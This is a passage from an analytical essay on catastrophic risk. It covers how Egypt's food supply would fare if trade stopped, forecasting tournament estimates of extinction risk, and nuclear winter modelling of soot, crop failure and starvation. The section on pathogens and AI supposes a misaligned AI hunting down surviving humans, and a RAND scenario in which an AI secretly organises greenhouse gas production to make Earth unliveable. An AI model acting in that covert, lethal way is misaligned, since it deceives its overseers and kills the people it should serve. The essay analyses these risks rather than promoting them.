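After that, Egyptians have 45% of their usual wheat. Wheat provides about 35% of the average food supply of about 3,300 calories per person per day, so the loss removes about 635 calories and leaves 2,665. Relief agencies plan on 2,100, so Egypt could in principle feed everyone if the government shared out the food fairly evenly and people wasted little of it.

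The loss of farm inputs is more dangerous. Egypt makes its own nitrogen fertiliser, but from natural gas, some of which it imports. In June 2025, Egyptian fertiliser plants shut down when Israel cut gas exports to Egypt during its war with Iran. Suppose the lack of fertiliser, fuel and pesticides cuts the remaining food by 40%, a figure near the top of Mörsdorf's range.

| Stage | Calories per person per day |
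|---|---|
| Normal year | 3,300 |
| Wheat imports stop and stocks run out | 2,665 |
| Remaining food falls by 40% | 1,600 |
| People eat the maize that livestock used to eat | up to 1,960 |

The last row assumes that Egypt usually grows 7 million tonnes of maize, nearly all of it for animal feed, and still harvests 60% of that. It leaves out the meat and eggs that people would give up. At 1,960 calories many people would go hungry, and if food were shared at all unevenly, the poorest would die. Egypt also normally imports most of its cooking oil and much of its animal feed, which would make the shortage worse. A country like this could therefore survive losing a supplier if it were decently governed, but it might not survive losing suppliers and farm inputs together.

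### Reasons the chain might break

The example assumes that Egyptians keep eating as usual until stocks run out. A government that saw the shortage coming could ration wheat. If it cut use from 20 million tonnes a year to 15 million on the first day, the same stocks would last 4 ÷ (15 − 9) ≈ 0.67 years, or eight months, which would give it nearly twice as long to find a new supplier.

Some grain would still be for sale. Australia, Argentina and Kazakhstan together export around 45 million tonnes of wheat in a normal year, four times what Egypt buys. India, Thailand, Vietnam and Pakistan sell most of the world's traded rice. But other importers would be bidding too, and rice exporters are the most likely to close their borders. Still, it is hard to imagine every border staying closed for years when a shipload of rice would buy almost anything. Even *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of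 Agriculture* (2025), which examines a world where every crop dies, calls complete self-reliance by every country unlikely.

Farmers would also respond to the shortage. With bread at five times its old price, they would plant grain on land now used for cotton or flowers. In Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?*, a researcher discussing the crop-yield study made a similar point about incentives, saying farming is not "a command-and-control sector". The statistical model leaves out most of this adaptation.

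Some places depend much less on the trade network. Argentina grows enough food for several times its population. Losing trade would barely affect subsistence farmers, though some buy fertiliser. But they have little spare food to send to the cities.

Cuba and North Korea are useful precedents, because both lost their main source of cheap fuel and fertiliser within a few years when the Soviet Union collapsed. In Cuba, the average diet fell from about 2,900 calories a day to about 1,900. The government rationed food, people rode bicycles and grew vegetables in the cities, and there was no famine. In North Korea, between several hundred thousand and a few million people starved, with many estimates at 3% to 5% of the population. Both governments are still in power, so hunger on this scale need not destroy a state, though both were unusually good at controlling their people and could still get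 some help from abroad.

The forum essay *Systemic Cascading Risks* describes a more general objection from its critics, which is that every link added to a causal chain makes the whole claim less likely. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of completing all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. This should lower confidence in any particular account of how Egypt would fall. It weakens the broader claim less, because a country can go hungry by several routes, and a failure of payments makes a failure of shipping more likely.

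### The disruptions of 2020 to 2026

Since 2020 world trade has been disrupted by a pandemic, a war between two major grain exporters, attacks on ships in the Red Sea and a partial closure of the Strait of Hormuz. The National Academies report that the 2022 invasion of Ukraine disrupted almost a third of the world's wheat market. World food prices rose sharply, and poor households suffered most.

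Egypt replaced much of its Ukrainian wheat in 2022, but importers couldn't get enough dollars, and in September some 700,000 tonnes of wheat sat in Egyptian ports while mills ran short. This supports the part of the argument about payments. Sri Lanka ran out of foreign currency and then fuel, and in July 2022 protesters drove out the president. But the courts, army and civil service kept working, and parliament chose a successor within days.

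Wars disrupted supplies of both grain and fertiliser in 2026. After Russia attacked cargo ships at Odesa in late July, Ukraine exported 463,000 tonnes of grain in the first nine days of August, about a third of its earlier pace, according to Exame's *Guerras, fertilizantes e clima podem trazer nova onda de instabilidade* (2026), which reports a study by the Council on Foreign Relations. Ukraine in turn damaged two grain terminals at the Russian port of Novorossiysk. The war between the United States and Iran had already disrupted fertiliser shipments through Hormuz. Wheat prices in the northern hemisphere rose by an average of 24% between January and July. Farmers bought less fertiliser after its price jumped in April, so some of the damage may appear only in later harvests.

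No country collapsed because of these shocks, but they were small compared with a nuclear war. Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues looked at harvests from 1961 to 2023 and found that a typical country's harvest was down about 30% in its worst year, while the world total rarely fell by more than 5%. A region that lost crops could therefore draw on surpluses elsewhere. The main financial centres and most big ports also stayed open, and other countries were still able to help. India, for example, lent Sri Lanka about 4 billion dollars in 2022. After a war that destroyed New York, London, Rotterdam and Shanghai, a country in Sri Lanka's position would have far fewer countries to ask for help.

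### What would settle the question

Much of the disagreement is about how long each country's stocks would last under rationing and how long it would need to find new supplies. Estimating the first requires an inventory of food, fuel, fertiliser, essential drugs and spare parts, including what private companies hold. Governments could estimate the second by rehearsing, for example by trying to arrange a grain shipment from Argentina without using dollars, SWIFT or a European insurer, and seeing how many weeks it took.

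Researchers would then need a trade model in which governments can ban exports, importers can find new sellers and payments can fail. The case for worldwide collapse would be strong if most importers ran out of supplies before new ones arrived, even with sensible rationing. If only a few ran out, there would be terrible famines, but many states would still function. A United Nations scientific panel could begin this work in its report on the effects of nuclear war, which is due in 2027 and will cover the global economy and farming.

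## The case that only pathogens and misaligned AI could reach everyone

If Egypt and fifty countries like it ran out of food and their governments fell, there would still be potato farmers in the Andes and fishers in Indonesian villages who had never bought much from abroad. People who hold the third view accept that a nuclear war or a supereruption could be the worst disaster in history, but they expect some people, probably many millions, to survive it. They think only an engineered pathogen or a misaligned AI could kill these farmers and fishers too.

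Proponents argue that the harm from nuclear war, supereruptions and electromagnetic pulses would stop before it reached everyone. Warheads run out, ash thins with distance and an electromagnetic pulse is over in minutes. A virus doesn't weaken as it spreads, because every infected person produces more of it, and an AI system with hostile aims could look for the people it had missed.

The claim only makes sense if "reach" means kill. If it means harm, the claim is false, because soot in the stratosphere could dim the sun over every country.

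### Who holds this view

The best-known version of this case comes from *The Precipice* (2020) by Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher then at Oxford. He estimated the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe within about a century. Hadshar, who wrote up some of the forecasts discussed below, lists Ord's figures as 10% for AI, 3.3% for engineered pathogens, 0.1% for nuclear war and 0.01% for natural pathogens. These include permanent dystopias and collapses without recovery, so his estimates of the chance that everyone dies would be lower. Some specialists are much less worried than Ord about pathogens. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, Snyder-Beattie and Millett called the likelihood of extinction primarily from an engineered pathogen "extremely low", though they didn't rule it out.

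Carl Shulman agrees with Ord that nuclear war is a minor extinction threat by itself. In a comment on the forum essay *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, he put the chance that it directly kills everyone by 2100 well below 0.1%. He is more concerned about what else states might use in an all-out war, including pandemic weapons, which the Soviet Union developed for such a war, and drone swarms that could kill survivors in bunkers. A commenter on another essay, *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, likewise expects an all-out war to make the release of a hidden bioweapons arsenal far more likely. The essay's author asked for evidence, but there isn't much, because no such war has happened and we know only some of what states prepared for.

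Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. He and two colleagues set out to disprove the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI conclusively an extinction threat. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he writes that they think nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, even if an AI controlled every warhead. People are too numerous and too spread out, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

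They did accept pathogens as a plausible threat. Vermeer thinks someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that kills nearly 100% of the people it infects, but the pathogens would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. He mostly treats AI as a possible user of other weapons, whereas Ord treats it as a separate hazard, and the largest one.

Vermeer's team also found an exception to the claim that only pathogens and misaligned AI could reach everyone. A few hundred megatons of certain industrial greenhouse gases, far more potent than carbon dioxide, could make the whole planet too hot for people. In the team's scenario an AI secretly organises the production, but the gases would heat the Earth just as much if people made them.

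The forum essay *The Risk of Extinction From Non-AI Threats Seems Really Low* goes further than any of them and drops pathogens from the list. Its author expects survivors unless an agent hunts down every human or the Earth becomes unliveable for thousands of years. The essay suggests that, in principle, one woman in a bunker with enough food and stored sperm could repopulate the planet. This plan is very fragile, because she could easily die in her first childbirth. The idea is more believable with a few hundred people in several bunkers, since a virus can't get into a bunker unless something carries it in.

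### A model of separated groups

A small model shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a catastrophe leaves *k* groups of people who have no contact with one another, and each group has a probability *s* of surviving in the long run. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die is:

(1 − *s*)^*k*

If 500 groups each have an independent 1% chance of survival, the chance that they all die is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Humanity therefore has a better than 99% chance of surviving, even though each group is almost certain to die.

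Now add a common cause, a single factor that kills all the groups together with probability *c*. Everyone dies if the common cause strikes, or if it doesn't strike and every group happens to fail separately. The total is:

*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)^*k*

If *c* is 5%, the chance that the same 500 groups all die out is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0066, or about 5.6%. The table shows the results for fewer or more groups, each still with a 1% chance of survival.

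| Number of groups | No common cause | *c* = 0.1% | *c* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.5% | 60.5% | 62.5% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| 5,000 | practically zero | 0.1% | 5.0% |

These inputs are only illustrations, and nobody has measured *s* or *c* for any real catastrophe. But they show that once there are many groups, the chance of extinction is nearly equal to *c*, so better preparation within each group makes little difference. If each of the 500 groups had a 2% chance of surviving instead of 1%, the chance that they all failed independently would drop from 0.7% to 0.004%. But with a 5% chance of a common cause of failure, the total chance of extinction would only fall from 5.6% to 5.0%.

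The argument therefore depends on *c*, which its supporters think is close to zero for bombs, ash and pulses, and high enough to worry about for pathogens and AI. To kill every group with bombs, someone would have to aim at each one, and the number of warheads limits that. A disease that spread for months without symptoms could infect people nearly everywhere before anyone thought of isolating, because even distant groups would still be in contact while it spread. With a misaligned AI, the same system would be working against every group, and it could try again with any that survived its first attempt.

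The model has a weakness that favours this argument. It assumes that a common cause either kills everyone or does nothing, but many shared conditions merely make survival harder everywhere. Suppose there is an even chance that a catastrophe turns out mild, with each group having a 1.9% chance of survival, or severe, with each having 0.1%. The average is still 1%. But the chance that all 500 groups die is now:

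½ × 0.981^500 + ½ × 0.999^500 ≈ 30%

This 30% is over forty times the 0.7% for independent groups, even though nothing in the example kills everyone at once. Almost all of it comes from the severe case.

This matters for nuclear winter and volcanic winter. Nobody knows how much soot would rise from burning cities, but whatever the amount, it would affect everyone on Earth. To treat *c* as near zero for a nuclear war, you need evidence that some places would have good odds of survival even with a great deal of soot. New Zealand is the usual example, because an island in the southern ocean should cool less than the middle of a northern continent. But a commenter under *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* points out that refugees might overwhelm it, and then the group with the best odds would no longer be separate from the rest.

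### The tournament's forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, asked participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to estimate the risks from these hazards. The 169 participants were 89 "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens or existential risk in general.

The tournament ran from June to October and had four stages, as Clancy (2024) describes in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others of their own type (superforecasters or experts), then in teams that mixed the two, and finally saw the work of other teams. They could revise their forecasts at every stage and typically spent dozens of hours on the task. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes,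 so for long-range questions the organisers rewarded participants for correctly predicting what others would answer.

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. They kept catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main discussions because they feared that participants would give someone harmful ideas. Instead, they asked about these risks in separate surveys before and after the tournament. Williams reports the results in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, using the later survey for pathogens. The last column divides the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe, as a rough measure of how often forecasters expected a catastrophe to kill nearly everyone.

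| Hazard | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% (1 in 54) |
| Nuclear weapons | Experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% (1 in 15) |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.18% (1 in 556) |
| Natural pathogens | Experts | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1.2% (1 in 85) |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% (1 in 80) |
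| Engineered pathogens | Experts | 3% | 1% | 33% (1 in 3) |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% (1 in 6) |
| AI | Experts | 12% | 3% | 25% (1 in 4) |

The ratios support the argument for AI. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they thought extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. The AI experts' numbers were much higher, but their ratio was similar. Both groups evidently thought that if AI killed a tenth of humanity, there was a fair chance it would kill nearly everyone else too.

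The support is much weaker for pathogens. Natural pathogens have the lowest ratio in both groups, so the argument has to be about engineered ones. The experts' ratio for engineered pathogens is one in three, the highest in the table, but the superforecasters' is one in eighty, lower than their ratio for nuclear war. The superforecasters also thought nuclear weapons were about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, whereas Ord estimates that engineered pathogens are 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

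The experts' figure for engineered pathogens comes from only seven people, because half of the original fourteen didn't complete the final survey. The nuclear figure comes from thirteen experts and the AI figure from about thirty. Williams also reports that experts across all fields, taken together, ranked biological threats below both nuclear weapons and AI as a cause of extinction. Dividing one median by another is also crude, because the person with the middle forecast for catastrophe is usually not the one with the middle forecast for extinction.

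The experts aren't a very independent check on Ord either. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, which quotes the full report, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Ord helped found that movement, and many of its members have long regarded AI and engineered pandemics as the main threats to humanity's survival.

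The participants' written arguments help explain some of these numbers. For nuclear war, they noted that attackers would have little reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands, and they disagreed a great deal about nuclear winter. Some also used remoteness as an argument against extinction from AI, because millions of people live in very remote places and an AI might not think killing them was worth the great effort required. Others replied that an AI might wipe people out by using up resources they needed, without ever setting out to find them. If so, the argument doesn't need its "search" part, and the AI would act more like the greenhouse gases in Vermeer's scenario.

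### How much the forecasts are worth

Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By September 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and they published the scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, but as individuals, neither group beat a simple forecast that nothing would change.

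Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

This is a reason to raise the superforecasters' chance of an AI catastrophe, because some of their optimism came from doubting that very capable AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% if human-level AI existed by 2070, compared with the 0.225% they had given for extinction from AI without that condition. But being wrong about how fast AI would improve doesn't show that they were wrong about how lethal it would be, and the ratio of extinction risk to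 catastrophe risk might not change. The institute also found no significant correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, so we can't use the accuracy scores to decide whose extinction forecasts to trust.

Newer surveys don't repeat the comparison across hazards. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Those outcomes include more than extinction itself, and there is no matching figure for nuclear war or pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute published a survey on biosecurity risks from language models in July 2025 and started a panel of experts on AI progress that November, but neither replaces the 2022 ratios.

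More discussion seems unlikely to settle the disagreement. The tournament offered money for persuading others, yet hardly anyone changed their mind in four months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but is easier to understand if they were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, with little fear that events would soon prove them wrong. The gap is large enough to change policy. Clancy calculates that the experts' estimate of the yearly extinction risk from engineered pathogens is about 140 times the superforecasters'. In his model, speeding up science might do more harm than good if the experts are right, but is worthwhile if the superforecasters are right, unless we value the distant future enormously.

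Individual participants also disagreed far more than the medians show. According to the forum post *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, the 95th percentile estimate of yearly extinction risk from AI was 489,000 times the 5th percentile estimate. For nuclear weapons, it was 5,760 times. Some of this spread may come from how people handle very small numbers. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. One of its employees guessed that the wording affected tournament participants less because they had more practice with probabilities or more settled views. But even a much smaller effect could exceed the differences between hazards in the table.

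A more basic objection is that nobody can check such small probabilities. If something hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that its probability per trial is below 3/*n* (the statistical "rule of three"). To confirm that the risk of nuclear extinction is below the superforecasters' 0.074%, we would need 3 ÷ 0.00074, or about 4,050, periods as long as the one from 2022 to 2100. This would take around 316,000 years with nuclear weapons and no extinction, roughly as long as our species has existed.

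When estimates can't be tested, people can defend wildly different numbers. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* puts the yearly risk of nuclear extinction at about 1 in 170 billion, some 600,000 times lower than the superforecasters' median implies. A critic called this extremely overconfident for something so hard to model. The author answered that some tiny probabilities are reasonable, such as the chance that a person grows to be ten metres tall. The critic replied that we have billions of people's heights to go on but no nuclear wars, and added that the estimate has to average over our uncertainty. If there is a 10% chance that the true risk is at least 0.001%, then the risk we should act on is at least 0.0001%, even if it is zero in every other case. The author agreed with the principle but still expected the estimate to be astronomically low.

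The critics have the stronger argument, because one of the main inputs to the low estimate is very weak. The author assumed a one-in-a-million chance of extinction if the world couldn't grow enough food, based on a typical mammal species lasting a million years. As another commenter objected, that lifespan is an average over all conditions, so it is a poor guide to how a species fares when most of its food disappears. This is a good reason not to treat the risk as practically zero, though it doesn't show that the superforecasters' figure is right.

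Vermeer was sceptical of probability forecasts from the start, so his team asked what each kind of extinction would physically require. Critics can then dispute a particular step, such as whether an island that closed its ports in time would stay free of infection.

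## How much a nuclear war would cool the world and cut its food

People in Brazil or Indonesia would probably escape the blast and fallout of a nuclear war, and might survive the loss of trade. But if burning cities put enough soot into the stratosphere, less sunlight would reach these countries too, and their crops could fail. Estimates of how many people would then starve range from almost none to more than 5 billion.

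Much of that range comes from uncertainty about how much soot a war would produce and how high the soot would rise. Researchers agree much more about how a given amount of soot high in the atmosphere would affect the climate.

### From warheads to soot

A rough estimate of the soot that reaches the stratosphere multiplies five quantities:

*N* × *A* × *F* × *e* × (1 − *r*)

*N* is the number of warheads that set a city on fire, *A* is the area each one burns, and *F* is the fuel that burns per square metre. A fraction *e* of that fuel turns into soot, and rain washes out a share *r* of the soot as it rises.

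The fire at Hiroshima burned about 13 square kilometres. Suppose 100 warheads each do the same in crowded city centres with 160 kilograms of fuel per square metre. If 2% of the fuel becomes soot and rain removes a fifth of that:

100 × 13 million m² × 160 kg/m² × 0.02 × 0.8 ≈ 3.3 billion kg

This is 3.3 teragrams (Tg), or 3.3 million tonnes. In suburbs with 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the same 100 warheads would produce only 0.2 Tg.

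Researchers can only guess how many warheads a nuclear war would use. For a war between the major powers, they often assume 150 Tg of soot, based on *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, a 2008 article by Brian Toon, Alan Robock and Richard Turco (the 1980s review has the same title). In that scenario, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each hit cities and industry in seven countries. That is more warheads than are now deployed worldwide, and the scenario leaves none for missile silos.

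The National Academies think a country would be more likely to use about half its arsenal. Their largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, and they want future studies to include a realistic mix of urban and non-urban targets. If soot were proportional to the number of warheads, 2,000 on cities would produce about 68 Tg of soot, or 34 Tg if only half of them hit cities. The true figures would probably be higher, because the first warheads would burn the densest districts and later ones would add less.

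The evidence about fire is old and limited. Hiroshima had a firestorm, in which many fires merge and draw in air from all sides, but Nagasaki did not, even though it was hit by a more powerful bomb. Today's cities contain more concrete than wartime Japanese ones, but also far more plastic. The Academies say that researchers know little about how much fuel cities contain or how rubble burns, and that a blast wave can blow out some fires while starting others.

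The soot fraction depends on what burns, since oil and plastic give much blacker smoke than wood. According to CISAC's announcement of a lecture by Toon, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings.

Scientists have, however, watched smoke rise into the stratosphere from large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20. The smoke absorbed sunlight, warmed the air around it and climbed further. It travelled round the world and lasted for months. This is good evidence that sunlight can make soot rise, but those fires sent up only 0.006 to 0.02 Tg of soot. Even a war that sent up 5 Tg would produce at least 250 times as much.

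The height the soot reaches matters because soot in the lower atmosphere comes down within days or weeks, mostly in rain, while soot in the stratosphere, where there is no rain, can stay up for years. The Academies list the amount of soot that rain would remove as a major unknown.

### The dispute over the fires

Scientists have argued about nuclear war's effect on the climate since 1983, when Turco, Toon, Carl Sagan and two colleagues introduced the term "nuclear winter". Edward Teller of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory called Sagan a "propagandizer". According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), Teller didn't directly deny that the climate might cool, but said there were too many uncertainties to know.

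The current round of modelling began in 2007, when Robock, Toon and colleagues simulated a war in which India and Pakistan exploded 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons over each other's cities. They started the climate simulation with 5 Tg of soot high in the atmosphere. In the simulation, the average global temperature fell by more than 1°C and the soot stayed up for years. According to Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019), the growing season in much of the northern hemisphere would be up to 20 days shorter in the first year.

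Reisner and colleagues (2018), at the Los Alamos laboratory, found in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* that the same 100 weapons would cause only a small, brief cooling, mostly around the Arctic. They simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke, whereas the earlier study assumed that the soot was already high up. The fires made about 4 Tg of soot, almost as much as in the earlier study, but most of it stayed too low to last.

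In *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), G. D. Hess compared the Los Alamos study with one from Toon and Robock's side and traced the disagreement to the source of the soot and the type of fire. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen had similarly objected in 2019 that Los Alamos based its fire on a suburb of Atlanta, where fuel is sparse, and simulated only the first 40 minutes. The model also left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses in a rising plume. That heat would push the smoke higher.

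The Los Alamos team defended its result in *Reply to comment by Robock et al* (2019), arguing that more fuel does not necessarily send more soot into the stratosphere, because a dense fire can run short of oxygen and burn slowly. Outsiders have trouble judging this because the Los Alamos data and code aren't easy to get, according to the review essay *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*.

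A third group, Wagman and colleagues at Livermore, tested different amounts of fuel in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). They modelled individual fire plumes and fed the results into a climate model. With 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the soot stayed low and had little effect on the climate, but with 160 kilograms it reached the stratosphere, and ZME Science reports a drop of 1 to 1.5°C in global surface temperature. That is about as much cooling as Robock and Toon's group found, but it lasted about four years rather than a decade or so.

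Ross thinks scientists disagree about the cooling along lines that match their institutions' interests. He says university scientists tend to find severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories, which would benefit from a more aggressive nuclear posture, tend to play it down and don't collaborate with the university scientists. This may explain why the argument has lasted so long, but results from Livermore, which is also a weapons laboratory, partly support the university side.

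Both sides could therefore be right about the fires they modelled. An attack on central Karachi or Mumbai would be more like the Robock and Toon scenario, while an attack on airfields at the edge of a city would be more like the Los Alamos one. The Los Alamos result also concerns 100 small weapons, so it is weak evidence about a war with 2,000 larger ones, some of which would hit oil refineries and dense city centres.

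### From soot to failed harvests

If the soot reaches the stratosphere, its effect depends on how long it stays there. In the 2007 simulations, the amount aloft fell by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) about every five years. At that rate, 55% would remain after three years and 14% after ten. Volcanic particles decline by the same factor in about one year, so only 5% would remain after three.

In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and eight colleagues published the most widely cited estimate of how this would affect food supplies, in *Nature Food*. They ran a global climate model with each of six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 Tg. They then fed the resulting temperature, rainfall and sunlight into a model of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and the ocean conditions into a model of fisheries.

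With 5 Tg of soot, the average temperature over the world's cropland fell by up to 1.5°C. With 150 Tg it fell by up to 14.8°C. The temperature was lowest within a year or two of the war and took more than ten years to recover. (For comparison, the whole planet was about 5°C colder than today at the height of the last ice age, though land cools more than ocean, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.)

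Simulated crop production fell by 7% over the first five years in the smallest war, by up to 50% with 47 Tg of soot, and by about 90% in the third and fourth years with 150 Tg. Fish catches fell less because the ocean cools slowly, but wild sea fish supply only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

Other models agree fairly well with the cooling from a given amount of soot, but there are fewer checks on the crop losses. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, cite a study in which Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues ran several crop models with 5 Tg of soot and found a loss of about 12% in the first year. Xia's estimate of 7% for a small war looks conservative by comparison. For the larger wars, her team ran one climate model once for each scenario, with one crop model. Most crop models come from research on today's climate or a warmer one, and none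 has been tested against crops grown in a nuclear winter.

### Deaths in each scenario

Xia and colleagues assumed that people would eat all stored food in the first year and that countries would not trade food. They then calculated how many people each country could feed in the second year if it gave them 1,911 calories a day, enough for a thin person to stay alive and keep working, and gave everyone else nothing.

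| Soot | Warheads on cities | Yield of each | Killed by the explosions | Without food after two years | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 | 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 Tg | 250 | 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 Tg | 250 | 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 Tg | 250 | 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
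| 47 Tg | 500 | 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 | 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan. The shares are based on the study's 2010 population of 6.7 billion. Robock and colleagues now estimate about 6 billion deaths for the largest war, even if nobody wastes food. That is roughly the same share of a larger population.

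If these figures are right, a war between two regional powers could kill more than a tenth of humanity and harm most countries. Roughly 15 to 18 times as many people would starve as would die in the explosions.

Some of the model's assumptions make the toll too high: farmers never move their crops or switch to hardier ones, and no country exports grain. Others make it too low: farmers have all the fertiliser, fuel and seed they need, damage to the ozone layer doesn't expose crops to more ultraviolet light, and each government distributes food with perfect efficiency. Nobody knows which group has the larger effect.

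### A calorie budget

The toll also depends on how people use the food they have. In 2010 the world's food supply was 2,855 calories per person per day, and households wasted about a fifth of it. Farmers also fed most of the world's maize and soybeans to animals, which turn only a small part of those calories into meat, milk and eggs.

With 47 Tg of soot, the food supply falls by 49% if farmers keep feeding their animals as before, which leaves about 1,450 calories. After the usual waste, people eat:

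2,855 × 0.508 × 0.8 ≈ 1,160 calories

If food could cross borders freely and went to as many people as possible at 1,911 calories each, it would feed 61% of the population (1,160 ÷ 1,911). The other 39%, about 2.6 billion people, would starve.

The table also shows this calculation for two further steps. In the first, people eat half the grain and soybeans that animals would otherwise have eaten. In the second, they also stop wasting food.

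| What people do | Calories, 47 Tg | Without food, 47 Tg | Calories, 150 Tg | Without food, 150 Tg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 1,160 | 2.6 billion | 430 | 5.2 billion |
| Eat half the animal feed | 1,450 | 1.6 billion | 520 | 4.9 billion |
| Also waste nothing | 1,810 | 0.4 billion | 650 | 4.4 billion |

With 47 Tg, these two changes save more than 2 billion lives. According to Xia and colleagues, there would be enough food for everyone if people also ate the other half of the feed. With 150 Tg, the same changes barely help, because so little feed is left.

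Trade makes a large difference in the middle of the range. Xia's own figure for 47 Tg, 2.5 billion deaths, assumes that people eat half the livestock feed and that no food crosses borders. The budget gives 1.6 billion deaths if people eat the same share of feed but food can move, so closed borders account for about 900 million of the deaths. The actual toll would probably be between the two, since some grain would still move but nobody would share it equally.

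### Countries that could still feed themselves

The cooling would harm farming most in the north. Growing seasons in Canada and Russia are already short, so a few degrees of cooling can end them before the grain ripens. In the tropics, the same cooling may do little damage, or even help crops that suffer from heat.

The next table shows how each country's food supply changes by the second year in Xia's model, with no trade and with half the animal feed going to people.

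| Country | 27 Tg | 150 Tg |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | −81% | −99% |
| China | −60% | −99.6% |
| United States | −33% | −99% |
| India | +3% | −65% |
| Pakistan | +22% | −84% |
| France | +28% | −99% |

The increases come partly from people eating the animal feed. India and Pakistan are also the countries at war in the 27 Tg scenario, and the model leaves out the damage to their farms, roads and power stations, so those two figures are not forecasts.

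With 150 Tg of soot, most countries can't supply their people with even the energy a resting body uses. Australia is the main exception, because it grows far more wheat than it eats and the cooler weather in the model does its wheat little harm. New Zealand also loses less than most countries. In a separate study of islands that might survive a nuclear winter, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson picked out these two, along with Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu.

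The Australian result depends heavily on how one model treats one crop, and Australia imports most of the fuel for its tractors. Xia and colleagues expect refugees from Asia to head for both Australia and New Zealand. Even so, the two countries together have over 30 million people, working governments and a large surplus of food in normal years. A nuclear winter would kill everyone only if their farming failed too, along with all the fishing villages and highland farms elsewhere. In the 150 Tg simulation, which comes nowhere near this, about a fifth of humanity still has food, which would be 1.6 billion people today.

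### Hardier crops and food without much sunlight

Newer crop research has started to look at how farmers could adapt. In a 2025 study, Yuning Shi and colleagues at Penn State simulated maize at more than 38,000 places. Production fell by 7% with 5 Tg of soot and by 80% with 150 Tg. Extra ultraviolet light, which would peak six to eight years after the war, could raise the worst loss to 87%. They estimated that production would take seven to twelve years to recover, according to Global Village Space's *Scientists outline nuclear winter scenario*. In the simulations, maize varieties that ripen quickly in cool weather raised harvests by about 10% compared with no adaptation. But farmers would need the right seed within months, so Shi and colleagues suggest preparing regional seed kits in advance.

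New work in 2026 has mostly extended this research to other wars and made it easier to do. Robock and colleagues cite a simulation of a nuclear conflict in Eastern Europe and a new public set of climate and impact data that other groups can use in their own models.

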